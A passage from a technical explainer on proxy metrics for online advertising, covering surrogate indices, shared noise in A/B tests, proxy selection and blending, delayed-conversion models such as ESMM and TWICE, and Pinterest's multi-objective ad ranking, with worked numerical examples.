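*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that surrogacy can fail even when clicks carry the whole effect, if something unobserved, such as keenness, affects both clicks and spending. Suppose a click is worth 50 cents and most of the difference in spending between the two groups comes from keenness. Then the 1.5 additional clicks bring in $0.75, not $3.38. Since the shop lost $1 overall, the displaced products must have cost it $1.75. Someone who clicks four times under the new model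 is probably less keen than someone who clicks four times under the old one, so the same number of clicks now predicts less spending.

### The surrogate index

Several proxies together may capture effects that one would miss. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to combine them. The method needs an experiment that recorded the short-term proxies, and a separate, older dataset with both the proxies and the long-term outcome. It has three steps.

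1. In the older data, fit a model that predicts the outcome from the proxies and from what was known about each person beforehand. Its prediction is the surrogate index.
2. Calculate the index for everyone in the experiment.
3. Compare the average index in the two groups. The difference is the estimated long-term effect.

If the model is linear, this means multiplying the effect on each proxy by its coefficient and adding the results. Suppose the older data suggest that, when the model includes both proxies, a click is worth 10 cents and a minute on the advertiser's website is worth 40 cents. If the model includes only clicks, a click appears to be worth 60 cents, because people who click also tend to stay.

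| Per 100 people | Additional clicks | Additional minutes | Predicted gain, clicks only | Predicted gain, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative ad | 2 | 5 | $1.20 | $2.20 |
| Clickbait ad | 4 | −1 | $2.40 | $0 |

The index ranks the informative ad above the clickbait ad, reversing the ranking by clicks alone. Athey and colleagues use a similar pair of ads to explain why several proxies are safer than one.

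The estimate is correct under three assumptions. The experiment must assign people to treatments without bias, which randomisation ensures. The proxies must together satisfy surrogacy. The samples must also be comparable, meaning that the same proxy values predict the same outcome in the older data as in the experiment. If the older data come only from informative ads, the value of a click estimated from them may be wrong for clickbait. An analyst can't test surrogacy with these two datasets alone, because neither contains both the treatment and the outcome.

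Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian job-training programme with nine years of results from four places. They hid Riverside's long-term results and used the other three places to learn how early employment predicts later employment. The first six quarters of data gave an estimate close to the true nine-year effect on employment, with standard errors 35% smaller than those from waiting for the full results. The index is more precise because it leaves out variation in the outcome that the proxies can't predict. But the smaller standard error doesn't reflect the risk that surrogacy is false, and Sigerson and colleagues warn that a precise estimate that later proves wrong can badly damage trust. They add that in Pandora's long experiment with the number of ads, methods that relied on non-experimental data often gave biased estimates of long-term effects, sometimes with the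 wrong sign.

The evidence on revenue is more encouraging. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) found that, after one month, estimates from a surrogate index were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months. In the same study, however, choosing whom to target by revenue in the first one to six months did no detectably better than the existing policy. As with the Bing bug, early revenue can be a poor guide to later revenue.

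Still, Sigerson and colleagues report that practitioners often find it hard to beat an "autosurrogate", the short-term version of the outcome. Netflix's 95% agreement between two-week and two-month decisions comes from a surrogate index of this kind. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, used 14 days of data from 1,098 test arms to predict a 63-day average. Of the changes that qualified for launch on the index, 79% also qualified on the two-month results, and these made up 65% of all the changes that did. None of the changes that qualified on the index turned out to be significantly harmful.

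Together, these figures imply that only about 10% of the arms qualified for launch, so a rule that launched nothing would have agreed with the two-month decision about 90% of the time. The first 14 days are also part of the 63-day average, which makes agreement more likely. Speed is a stronger argument for the index. With 65% recall, Netflix would need to run a little over 50% more tests to find as many good changes, but two-week tests could let it run up to four times as many.

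### Shared noise between metrics

A company with many past A/B tests can treat each test as one data point and check whether the changes that raised clicks also raised revenue. This avoids comparing keen shoppers with casual ones, because random assignment makes the two groups in each test alike on average, though not exactly alike.

Imagine a test of two identical systems. By chance, one group contains more keen shoppers, so it has both more clicks and more revenue. In another such test it has fewer of both. Plotted together, hundreds of these tests would show a strong relationship between the effect on clicks and the effect on revenue, although no test had any effect. In general,

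covariance of estimated effects = covariance of true effects + covariance of noise

Suppose changes that raise clicks tend to lower revenue slightly, with a correlation of −0.2 between the true effects. The noise has a correlation of 0.7, because the same people do the clicking and the spending, and for each metric its variance is twice that of the true effects. The correlation between the estimated effects is then

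(−0.2 + 2 × 0.7) ÷ (1 + 2) = +0.4

The company would conclude that clicks are a decent proxy when they are a harmful one. Running more tests of the same size would make it more confident in that wrong conclusion. Larger tests would help because they reduce the noise. With ten times as many users in each test, the correlation would be −0.05, and with a hundred times as many it would be −0.18.

In *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024) found this bias in 96 comparisons from Netflix's tests. When they cut each test to a million users, a short-term metric appeared to have about 50% more influence on a long-term one than it did with 15 million. Their simplest remedy is to estimate the covariance of the noise from individual users' data and subtract it. This reduced the bias by a median of about 63%, measured against the corrected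 result from the full-sized tests.

Another remedy is to split each test's users in half at random, then estimate the effect on clicks from one half and the effect on revenue from the other. The halves share the true effect but not the noise. A company can also check the size of the problem by reshuffling which users count as treated. Any relationship remaining between the estimated effects must come from noise.

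Removing the noise doesn't remove effects on revenue that bypass the proxy. If these effects are unrelated to the effect on the proxy, the corrected relationship still gives the part of the revenue effect that passes through the proxy. But if the changes that add the most clicks also annoy people most, the estimate of that part will be wrong.

### A proxy that depends on the size of the test

Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, a paper from Google, define the quality of a proxy as the correlation between its estimated effect in a new test and the true effect on the long-term outcome. For a single proxy this works out as

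quality = correlation of true effects ÷ √(1 + noise variance ÷ variance of true effects on the proxy)

A proxy therefore scores well if it moves with the outcome and a test can measure it precisely. Suppose the true effects of changes on clicks have a correlation of 0.5 with their effects on long-term revenue, and the true effects on purchases have a correlation of 0.9. In a test with a million users, the noise variance for clicks is a tenth of the variance of true effects on clicks, and the noise variance for purchases is ten times the variance of true effects on purchases.

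| Users in the test | Quality of clicks | Quality of purchases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| 100 million | 0.50 | 0.86 |

With these numbers, the company should use clicks for tests with fewer than about 4.3 million users and purchases for larger ones.

The method can also combine several proxies into a weighted average. Finding the best weights is mathematically the same as choosing the portfolio of shares with the highest return for its risk. Two closely correlated proxies won't both get a large weight, just as an investor gains little from holding two shares that always move together.

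Tripuraneni and colleagues assume that the true effects in past and future tests all come from one normal distribution, and they estimate these effects by fitting a model that separates them from the noise. This separation matters because, for many of the metrics they considered, the noise had a correlation of about 0.6 with the noise in the long-term outcome.

They evaluated the method on 307 real tests of a recommender system, always scoring the proxy on tests that they had not used to set its weights. One of their measures, the proxy score, counts only tests with a statistically significant long-term effect. It is the number in which the proxy moved significantly in the same direction, minus the number in which it moved significantly in the opposite direction, divided by the total. (An invented example in the paper has 554 tests, 79 of them with a significant long-term effect. The proxy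 gets 54 right and 7 wrong, so it scores 47 ÷ 79 = 0.59.)

| Metric | Share of tests with a significant effect on it | Proxy score | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| New combination | 18.1% | 0.666 | 0.302 |
| Earlier combination | 18.2% | 0.611 | 0.279 |
| First single metric | 6.2% | 0.611 | 0.174 |
| Second single metric | 36.8% | 0.222 | 0.258 |
| Third single metric | 16.6% | 0.104 | 0.030 |

The new combination did best on the last two measures, though only slightly better than the earlier one. A quality of 0.302 is also lower than it may sound. If the effects follow normal distributions centred on zero, the proxy has the same sign as the true long-term effect with probability

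½ + arcsin(0.302) ÷ π ≈ 60%

against 50% for a coin toss. Many of the errors would be in tests with hardly any effect, where they do little harm. Even so, the combination is much more useful for making many launch decisions than for making any single one.

### Sensitivity against agreement with the outcome

The earlier combination in the table comes from another Google method, described in *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics* (Zito, Greaves and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2023). The researchers separately measure how often a metric detects an effect (its sensitivity) and how closely its short-term effects correlate with effects on the long-term outcome. Their long-term outcome was the number of daily active users in the last week of a 30-day test, not revenue.

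Across more than 300 tests and 70 metrics, the more sensitive a metric was, the less it tended to agree with the outcome. The short-term count of daily active users had the highest correlation with the outcome and the lowest sensitivity. No single metric was best at both, so the researchers looked for the Pareto front, the set of weighted averages that couldn't improve in either sensitivity or correlation without getting worse in the other. They divided the range of sensitivity into 14 intervals and searched for the weights with the highest correlation in each.

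They then used one of these proxies on more than 500 tests over the next six months. It detected an effect 8.5 times as often as the short-term count of active users did. When the long-term effect was significant, the proxy was significant 72% of the time, compared with about 40% for the short-term count. The proxy never showed a significant effect in the wrong direction in these tests, though the researchers have seen this elsewhere, in less than 1% of experiments.

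A proxy that is significant far more often than the outcome will also favour many changes with no clear long-term effect. In tests of such changes, Zito and colleagues found that the estimated effect on the outcome was, on average, positive when the proxy was positive. A good proxy would produce this pattern, but so would noise shared by the two metrics. Their correlations aren't corrected for this noise either, and they acknowledge the difficulty.

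With this method, the company chooses a proxy from the Pareto front, based on statistics and on what it wants from the product. Zito and colleagues also advise trying larger, longer or better-targeted tests before building a proxy.

### Blending the proxy with the target

Often a test does measure the target outcome, only too imprecisely to be of much use alone. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, works out how much weight to give each metric in

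blended effect = a × estimated effect on proxy + (1 − a) × estimated effect on target

To predict the true effect on the target from the two noisy estimates, an analyst could run a regression. The weights would be the inverse of the covariance matrix of the estimates, multiplied by the covariances of the true effects with the true effect on the target. The covariance matrix of the estimates is that of the true effects plus that of the noise. Chou's company launches a change only if the blended effect is significantly positive, and this makes precision more valuable, so the noise gets multiplied by 1 + z², where z is the threshold for significance. The weights are then proportional to

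(covariance of true effects + (1 + z²) × covariance of noise)⁻¹ × covariance with the target's true effect

and add up to one. This is an approximation that works well unless tests are very small.

In Chou's main simulation, the true effects on proxy and target have a correlation of 0.8, and z is 1.645. With n users in each group, the formula simplifies to

proxy weight : target weight = 8.9 : (0.0036n − 2.9)

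The target's side grows with the size of the test while the proxy's side stays the same, so an infinitely large test would make a proxy unnecessary.

Chou simulated 1,000 batches of 100 tests, with between 1,000 and 20,000 users per group. At every group size, choosing launches with the blended metric produced a larger total gain in the target than choosing them with either metric alone. This was also true when a few changes had very large effects.

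The blended metric is worse at rejecting changes that have no effect on the target. The table shows the probability of launching such a change under Chou's settings.

| Users per group | Weight on proxy | Launches using proxy only | Launches using blend | Launches using target only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 93% | 28% | 28% | 5% |
| 5,000 | 37% | 39% | 30% | 5% |
| 20,000 | 11% | 45% | 21% | 5% |

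Larger tests make decisions based on the proxy alone worse, because they detect more changes that move only the proxy. Decisions based on the blend improve in the largest tests, but they still result in launching a useless change four times as often as decisions based on the target. The proxy's 11% weight has more influence than the figure suggests, because effects on the proxy are typically ten times as large as those on the target. Chou's formula does not penalise launching a change that has no effect on the target. A company that has to maintain every new feature might want a stricter rule.

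Chou also applied the method to 15 Netflix tests with 50 treatment arms, using clicks as the proxy and plays as the target. Clicks moved significantly in about 60% of the arms and plays in about 25%. At the median size of 5 million users per arm, the best blend put 52% of the weight on clicks. Below about 2 million users per arm, it put all the weight on clicks, and at 25 million it put about 90% on plays.

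Clicks were a good proxy here. Effects on clicks and plays were closely related, even after Chou split the users to remove shared noise. Clicks alone had a higher expected return than plays alone at every size in the data, and the blend had the highest expected return. These returns are predictions from a model fitted to the same 15 tests, rather than gains Netflix measured after a launch.

### PROXIMA's reliability score

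Amudala (2026), in *PROXIMA*, proposes a score for checking a proxy that a company already has:

reliability = 0.6 × C + 0.2 × directional accuracy + 0.2 × (1 − fragility)

C is the correlation between effects on the proxy and on the outcome, rescaled to between 0 and 1. Directional accuracy is the share of tests in which the two effects have the same sign. Fragility is the share of user groups in which the proxy moves in the opposite direction from the overall long-term effect. For example, a change might increase viewing among new users but reduce it among regular ones, and the average would not show this difference.

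Amudala had no collection of real tests, so he built 80 from public data. He cut one large advertising trial by Criteo into 50 random slices and simulated 30 tests with data from 7,176 users of a video app. The best proxies scored 0.80 on the first dataset and 0.62 on the second, and matched the correct launch decision 98.4% of the time on average.

That agreement is weak evidence. All 50 slices come from one trial of one treatment, so they share one true effect and differ only by chance. Launching was the correct decision in every slice and in 29 of the 30 video tests. Always launching would therefore have matched the best proxies exactly. Choosing by correlation alone picked the same proxies.

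An uninformative metric can score well. On the video data, a metric that rose by a random amount in every test and every user group would score about 0.69, more than the best real proxy. Checking user groups separately is still sensible, but measured effects in small groups often change sign by chance, and Amudala doesn't correct for this.

### When past experiments stop being a guide

With few past tests, none of these methods can distinguish a good proxy from a mediocre one. If 15 tests show a correlation of 0.5, the 95% interval runs from about 0 to 0.8, before allowing for shared noise. With 300 tests, it runs from 0.41 to 0.58. To learn weights for ten proxies from experiments alone, a company needs at least ten long experiments, and in practice many more. The surrogate index avoids this requirement by using ordinary user data, but it depends on the surrogacy assumption.

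The tests that a company keeps running are also unrepresentative. Sigerson and colleagues report that teams usually end experiments early when effects are very large, and are especially quick to stop obviously bad ones. The record therefore contains few examples of harmful changes, which it is most important for a proxy to detect.

A proxy chosen from past experiments may also fail when the change being tested is of a new kind. Most practitioners at their workshop thought that a surrogate index works only for experiments of the same class, so one learned from tests of notifications could be very misleading for tests of ranking. The methods from Google and Netflix rest on a similar assumption, that past and future effects come from one distribution. Blending the proxy with the target offers some protection in large tests, where most of the weight is on the target, but it would offer none in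 Netflix's smaller tests, where all the weight is on clicks.

The record can also mislead once teams target the proxy, as Goodhart's law predicts. One participant described a company that finds activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60. A team then sends everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 rises, but nobody has formed a habit. The old tests didn't reveal this problem because none of the earlier changes worked this way. PROXIMA's score would also stay high if the company calculated it from those tests.

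Google refits its proxy every five or six months, but this helps only if the newer tests run long enough to measure the outcome. Zito and colleagues found that the best check was to withhold from some users all the changes launched because they improved the same proxy. If the proxy has kept rising but long-term outcomes are no different between users who got the changes and users who didn't, the company needs another proxy. Even a few of these long experiments are worth running because they can reveal a bad proxy, though building a good one takes more of them.

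## Changing what the model is trained to optimise

A company whose model chases worthless clicks can train it on something closer to revenue. Suppose a platform has four ads to choose from.

| Per 1,000 impressions | Prize quiz | Home-makeover video | Phone case | Sofa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 30 | 15 | 12 | 8 |
| Total minutes on the advertiser's page | 2.5 | 30 | 6 | 12 |
| Purchases | 0 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
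| Value of the purchases | $0 | $5 | $9 | $80 |

A model that maximises clicks picks the quiz, one that maximises time picks the video, one that maximises purchases picks the phone case, and one that maximises sales value picks the sofa. The sofa brings in by far the most money, but it sells only once per 10,000 impressions, so a model would need tens of thousands of impressions to learn what the sofa ad is worth. It can learn that people click on the quiz after a few hundred.

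### Clicks weighted by time

The smallest change is to keep training on clicks but count a click for more if the person stayed longer afterwards. The platform multiplies the log-loss penalty for each clicked impression by a weight w and leaves the others alone:

−w × log(p) if the person clicked, −log(1 − p) if not

For an ad with many impressions, the total penalty is lowest when

p ÷ (1 − p) = total weight of the clicks ÷ impressions without a click

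If the weight is the number of minutes on the page, the quiz gets 2.5 ÷ 970 = 0.003 and the video gets 30 ÷ 985 = 0.03. Clicks are rare, so these numbers are close to the expected minutes per impression. A platform that needs click probabilities to calculate bids now has to predict them separately. Capping the weights also makes sense, because otherwise someone who leaves a tab open for an hour counts as much as 720 people who leave after five seconds.

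Pinterest compared duration-weighted clicks with two other training labels in a live test. *Fine-Tuned LLM as a Complementary Predictor Improving Ads System* (Yang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a new way of finding candidate ads. A language model reads a summary of a user's searches, page visits and past purchases, and names 20 advertisers the user is likely to buy from. A smaller retrieval model then picks ads from those advertisers and passes them to the later ranking stages.

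When the engineers trained the retrieval model on impressions, more of its ads survived the later stages, but users engaged with the ads less. This is expected, because an ad gets an impression only if the later stages choose it, so the model learns to imitate those stages. Conversions were too sparse for stable training. Clicks weighted by duration gave the best balance between survival and engagement.

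The paper gives no figures for this comparison and doesn't explain how the weights depend on time. It does report that the new method increased return on ad spend by 4.94% for shopping ads in the United States (p = 0.021), but that figure measures the benefit of adding the whole method, not of choosing one label over another. Clicks may also have been good enough only because the language model had already learned from conversions which advertisers a user might buy from, and the retrieval model just had to choose among their ads.

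Watch time is still a proxy. The home-makeover video holds people's attention but sells almost nothing, much as viewers spent time on some YouTube videos and later regretted it.

### Predicting clicks and purchases together

The next step is to predict the purchase itself. The obvious method is to train one model on impressions to predict clicks and another on clicks to predict purchases, then multiply the two predictions. But the second model has little training data, all of it from people who clicked. If nearly everyone who clicked on an ad for climbing shoes was a climber, the model has hardly any evidence about other people, but the platform still needs a prediction for them.

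Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Entire Space Multi-Task Model*, proposed a solution known as ESMM, which they developed for recommendations in Alibaba's shopping app Taobao. Their logs contained 8.95 billion impressions, 324 million clicks and 1.77 million purchases, so a model that learns only from clicks ignores 96% of the impressions. ESMM has one network for the clickthrough rate (CTR) and one for the conversion rate (CVR), and uses the identity

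P(click and purchase) = P(click) × P(purchase after a click)

Training minimises the sum of two log losses, both calculated over all impressions:

loss = log loss(click, pCTR) + log loss(click and purchase, pCTR × pCVR)

The conversion network has no loss of its own and learns only through the product of pCTR and pCVR. If 1,000 impressions of an ad lead to 20 clicks and one purchase, the click loss pushes pCTR towards 2% and the other loss pushes the product towards 0.1%, so pCVR has to move towards 5%.

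A platform could instead train separate models for clicks and for click-and-purchase, then divide the second prediction by the first to get the conversion rate. But when the predicted click rate is small, a slight error in it can push the result above 100%. If the models predict 0.6% for click-and-purchase and 0.5% for a click, the conversion rate comes out at 120%. ESMM avoids this because each network's output is always between 0 and 1.

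The two networks also share their embeddings, so the conversion network can use what the click network learns about a product from millions of impressions. Ma and colleagues compared several methods on a public sample of 84 million impressions and averaged ten runs of each.

| Method | AUC for purchases after a click | AUC for click and purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion model trained on clicks only | 0.660 | 0.621 |
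| Two separate models, one divided by the other | 0.676 | 0.636 |
| ESMM without shared embeddings | 0.683 | 0.644 |
| ESMM | 0.686 | 0.653 |

Most of the improvement came from using all the impressions. Sharing the embeddings added only 0.003 to the first measure, less than the typical variation between runs, and 0.009 to the second. On the full data, ESMM beat the model trained on clicks by about 0.02 on both measures. These are offline scores, and the paper reports no live test.

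The exact design of a multi-task model may not matter much. *An Analysis Of Entire Space Multi-Task Models For Post-Click Conversion Prediction* (O'Brien and Liu, 2021) tested several variants on Twitter's ads for mobile apps and found that they transferred about the same amount of useful information from clicks to conversions.

ESMM also doesn't fully solve the problem of learning from a selected group, because the data don't show what people who didn't click would have bought if they had. Later methods such as *DCMT* (2023) add a counterfactual mechanism to try to account for those unobserved outcomes. ESMM also assumes that every conversion follows a click, so if someone sees an ad, doesn't click and buys anyway, it records the impression as a failure. *MTL-MHOL* avoids this by predicting conversions directly for every impression, without requiring a click.

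### Purchases that haven't arrived yet

Ma and colleagues set aside the problem of late conversions, which they considered tolerable on Taobao. On many platforms it isn't.

The standard starting point is Olivier Chapelle's *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014). Chapelle trains two models at once. One predicts p, the probability that a click will ever lead to a conversion, and the other predicts how long the conversion will take. The delay follows an exponential distribution with rate λ, so the average delay is 1 ÷ λ. Both p and λ depend on the user and the ad. Safari, Altman and Loughin (2017), in *Display advertising*, write out the likelihood, which has one term for each kind of record:

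converted after d days: p × λe^(−λd)

not converted after a days: (1 − p) + p × e^(−λa)

The second line adds the probability that the person will never buy to the probability that they will buy later. An ordinary model includes only the first.

Suppose p is 10% and the average delay is 5 days. After one day only 1.8% of clicks have converted, and a model that took this as final would underestimate the conversion rate by more than four fifths. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a click with no conversion after a days will still convert is

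p × e^(−λa) ÷ (1 − p + p × e^(−λa))

which gives 8.3% after one day, 1.5% after ten days and 0.03% after thirty. So the absence of a purchase after one day hardly affects the estimate, while after thirty days the model can safely treat the click as a failure. Training can alternate between calculating these probabilities for all the unconverted clicks and refitting both models with them.

Real delays are often not exponential. For example, people shop at certain times of day, so purchases tend to come in waves. *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction* (Yoshikawa and Imai, 2018) estimates the shape of the delay distribution from the data, and its model predicted conversions better than Chapelle's on real data. Safari and colleagues point out that Chapelle's model is also slow to fit, although platforms need to refit their models often. They fit an ordinary model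 that treats every unconverted click as final, then correct its estimates for the share of conversions that would have arrived by the time of fitting.

*MTL-MHOL* divides the waiting time into windows and predicts the chance of a conversion in each, given that none has happened yet. If the chances are 2% for the first day, 1% for the rest of the week and 0.5% for the rest of the month, the overall conversion rate is

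1 − 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.995 ≈ 3.5%

This lets the first-day prediction learn from yesterday's clicks, and only the prediction for the last window has to wait a month. But splitting the conversions between windows leaves fewer for each, so the model also learns to predict a more common kind of engagement, which helps it as clicks help ESMM. The model did about as well as FSIW, an established method for delayed conversions.

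FSIW is no longer close to the best. *TWICE*, which Li and colleagues developed at Kuaishou, did considerably better in a comparison of eleven methods. The table includes Chapelle's model, MISS (the best of the older methods, from 2024), and two reference points. One is a model that treats the outcome an hour after the click as final. The other is a hypothetical model that learns everyone's 30-day outcome without waiting for it.

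| Method | AUC, Criteo data | Share of the gap closed | AUC, industrial data | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour outcomes | 0.8353 | 0% | 0.9076 | 0% |
| Chapelle's model | 0.8366 | 17.5% | 0.9090 | 9.3% |
| MISS | 0.8395 | 57.2% | 0.9160 | 56.0% |
| *TWICE* | 0.8413 | 81.8% | 0.9185 | 72.7% |
| 30-day outcomes without the wait | 0.8426 | 100% | 0.9226 | 100% |

FSIW closed 33.9% of the gap on the Criteo data and 25.3% on the industrial data.

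Like Chapelle's model, *TWICE* separates the final conversion rate from the delay, but learns them from different records. It adds each click to the training data once, after an hour, to learn the conversion rate. It uses purchases that come in over the next 30 days only to learn about delays.

A platform that takes these late purchases at face value can misjudge how long buyers wait. Suppose 2% of clicks convert, half on the same day and half on the next. An ad got 9,000 clicks yesterday and 1,000 today. Today's purchases then include 90 from yesterday's clicks and 10 from today's, which makes it look as if 90% of buyers waited a day. *TWICE* corrects for this by comparing each number with the total purchases expected from that day's clicks, which is 180 for yesterday's and 20 for today's. Half of each total arrived today, which matches the actual split.

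Li and colleagues tested *TWICE* live on 10% of traffic for eight days, then waited until every click had had its full 30 days to lead to a conversion. Conversions rose by 2.06% and revenue by 1.86% compared with the existing model, which already corrected for delays (both p < 0.01). Since revenue rose slightly less than conversions, advertisers didn't pay more per conversion. The platform's forecast of revenue rose by 2.49%, a third more than actual revenue. Part of the difference probably comes from calibration, because the old model predicted 3.9% too few conversions and *TWICE* only 1% too few. Higher predictions raise the forecast even if nobody buys more.

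### Ranking by value

Ranking ads by predicted purchases still puts the phone case above the sofa. To rank ads by value, a platform also has to predict how much people will spend. In the automated bidding described earlier, Li and colleagues at Alibaba calculate the bid by multiplying the chance of a purchase by the predicted sales value and a tuning parameter. If that parameter is 0.1, the advertiser bids a tenth of the expected sales value, which is $8 per thousand impressions for the sofa and $0.90 for the phone case.

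The product's price is a poor substitute for a predicted purchase value, because customers choose different versions of a product, use coupons and come back for more. Using the average purchase value for everyone can also make the model favour the wrong users. Suppose one group of users converts at 4% and spends $20 per purchase, while another group of the same size converts at 1% and spends $100. A click is worth $0.80 in the first group and $1 in the second. The average purchase is $36, and a model that assumed this for everyone would value a click at $1.44 in the first group and $0.36 in the second, and so favour the first. *Multi-Head Online Learning for Delayed Feedback Modeling* (2022) mentions that multiplying the predicted conversion rate by the predicted purchase value assumes the two are independent, and that the alternative is to predict value per click directly.

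The Alibaba researchers deal with repeat purchases by training one part of the model on clicks that led to a single purchase and another part on clicks that led to several. A third model estimates the probability of several purchases. If this is 30%, and the two parts predict $30 and $90, the combined prediction is

0.7 × $30 + 0.3 × $90 = $48

If the probability is below 10% or above 90%, the system uses only the more likely part. On the TRACE dataset, this approach, together with corrections for incomplete totals, was 2.19% more accurate than the best alternative.

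Refunds reduce value further, so a platform could train a model to predict the net conversion rate, which excludes returned purchases. *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction* compares predicting this rate in one step with predicting purchases and refunds separately. The two approaches ranked clicks almost equally well, with AUCs of 0.7514 and 0.7525, but the one-step model overestimated the net rate by 24% and the two-step model by only 4%. This difference matters a great deal if bids depend on the prediction. According to the paper, the one-step model can't distinguish a refund from a click that never led to a purchase, so it relies too much on signs that someone wants to buy.

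Late purchases make the net rate look too low and late refunds make it look too high, so correcting only for late purchases could make the estimate worse. The paper's hourly analysis tracks customers for six days after a click, although refunds can come weeks after a purchase.

Even a perfect prediction of net sales would include purchases that would have happened without the ad. And a platform that ranks by sales value rather than profit may favour expensive products with thin margins.

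### Several goals in one score

Most platforms don't rank by a single prediction, because they also want users to find the ads useful. They add up several predictions, each with its own weight. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Ranking Utility Tuning in the Ad Recommender System*, give the formula for Pinterest's ads:

score = p(goal) × bid + w₁ × p(action 1) + w₂ × p(action 2) + …

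The goal is whatever the advertiser is bidding for, such as a click or a conversion. The other terms represent value to users, and the actions include clicking, staying on the advertiser's page for more than 30 seconds, and buying. If the first term is below a minimum called the reserve price, the score is zero.

The weights work like prices. Suppose one ad earns $20 and gets 10 clicks per thousand impressions, and another earns $16 and gets 20 clicks. With a weight of w dollars per click, the scores are 20 + 10w and 16 + 20w, so the second ad wins if w is more than 40 cents. A platform that sets w at 50 cents will sacrifice up to 50 cents of revenue today for one more click.

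At Pinterest, managers from several departments used to set the weights by hand, and every user got the same ones. Yang and colleagues trained a network to choose them separately for each request. On at most 0.5% of requests, the system picked one of 1,000 combinations of weights and reserve price at random. The network then learned to favour combinations that had earned a high reward in similar circumstances, where

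reward = predicted revenue + α × p(click) + β × p(click over 30 seconds) + γ × p(conversion)

The researchers tried several versions of the reward in live tests. The results below compare each version with manual weights, among the users or requests that the new system covered.

| Reward | Revenue | Ad impressions | CTR | Clicks over 30 seconds, per impression | Conversion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
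| Predicted revenue only | +0.23% | −0.64% | −0.74% | −3.81% | −6.29% |
| Revenue plus the same click bonus for every campaign | −1.29% | −1.04% | +11.0% | +11.4% | −1.05% |
| Revenue plus a bonus that depends on the type of campaign | −0.16% | −0.08% | +9.71% | +7.73% | +1.26% |

The changes in revenue and impressions in the last row are not statistically significant. The paper doesn't report significance for the other two versions, so the 0.23% gain in revenue may be noise.

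Pinterest considers a 0.5% gain in CTR substantial, and here CTR rose by almost 10% with no detectable gain in revenue. Dividing revenue per impression by CTR implies that revenue per click fell by about 9%. This isn't a fall in the price of a click, because some of these advertisers pay for impressions or bid for conversions. The third version is still clearly better than manual weights for users and advertisers, since people clicked more, stayed longer and bought more often.

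The version that maximised revenue alone was the worst for advertisers. Its conversion rate was 6.29% lower, and its revenue gain might not be real. Advertisers would probably have lowered their bids if that version had kept running.

The second version did so badly on revenue partly because it gave a click bonus to campaigns whose advertisers pay by the impression. In those campaigns CTR rose by 15.87%, but revenue fell by 1.43% and impressions by 2.41%. These advertisers were paying to be seen by many people, but they gained clicks they hadn't asked for and lost some of their audience. When Yang and colleagues removed the bonus for these campaigns and gave their revenue more weight instead, revenue rose by 0.21% and impressions by 0.33%.

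Campaigns that pay for conversions showed a similar conflict. With a bonus based mainly on clicks, their revenue rose by 1.20% while the conversion rate fell by 1.09%. With a bonus for conversions alone, revenue rose by only 0.17% and the conversion rate rose by 0.28%. CTR still rose by 8.28%, so optimising for conversions didn't require giving up most of the clicks.

All these rewards were predictions from Pinterest's models, not actual clicks or sales. If a model overestimates how often people click on a certain kind of ad, the network learns to favour that kind. The rewards were also immediate, so training did not penalise the network for choosing ads that would annoy people into visiting less often. Yang and colleagues list long-term rewards as future work.

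The network gave more weight to clicks and less to conversions for people who had clicked often in the past. The researchers see this as successful personalisation. It could also mean showing clickable ads to habitual clickers, whose clicks were useless for predicting purchases in the m6d study.

### What the corrections cost

Each step after the click leaves less data to train on. Methods such as ESMM reduce this problem by also training on clicks, but if clicks are misleading for some kind of ad, what the model learns from them can be misleading too.

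Delay slows development. The eight-day test of *TWICE* took more than five weeks to produce a result, whereas a test of a click model could have ended on the eighth day. The system also has to store a prediction for every click for 30 days, and preparing each hourly update takes 25 minutes instead of 20.

A platform also needs permission to know what people buy on other companies' websites. Pinterest tested its language model's suggestions only on users in the United States who had opted in, and it runs the model only for people with a recorded conversion in the previous 90 days. When engineers removed the list of advertisers a person had bought from before, an early version of the model had the right advertiser among its first five suggestions ten percentage points less often. In a separate test, removing the pages people had visited on other sites lowered that rate by three points. So the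 data that privacy rules are most likely to restrict were the most useful. People who allow tracking may also shop differently from those who don't, so a model that learns from the first group could be wrong about the second.

Finally, someone has to decide the company's goals. Pinterest's network sets the weights in the ranking formula, but people chose α, β and γ. They set α to 1 and β to 0.5 for pay-per-click campaigns, α, β and γ to 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 for conversion campaigns, and all three to zero for impression campaigns. The paper doesn't derive these numbers. Past experiments can help to set them, as with a launch criterion that combines several metrics, but the choice still depends on how much revenue the company is prepared to give up now for more later.
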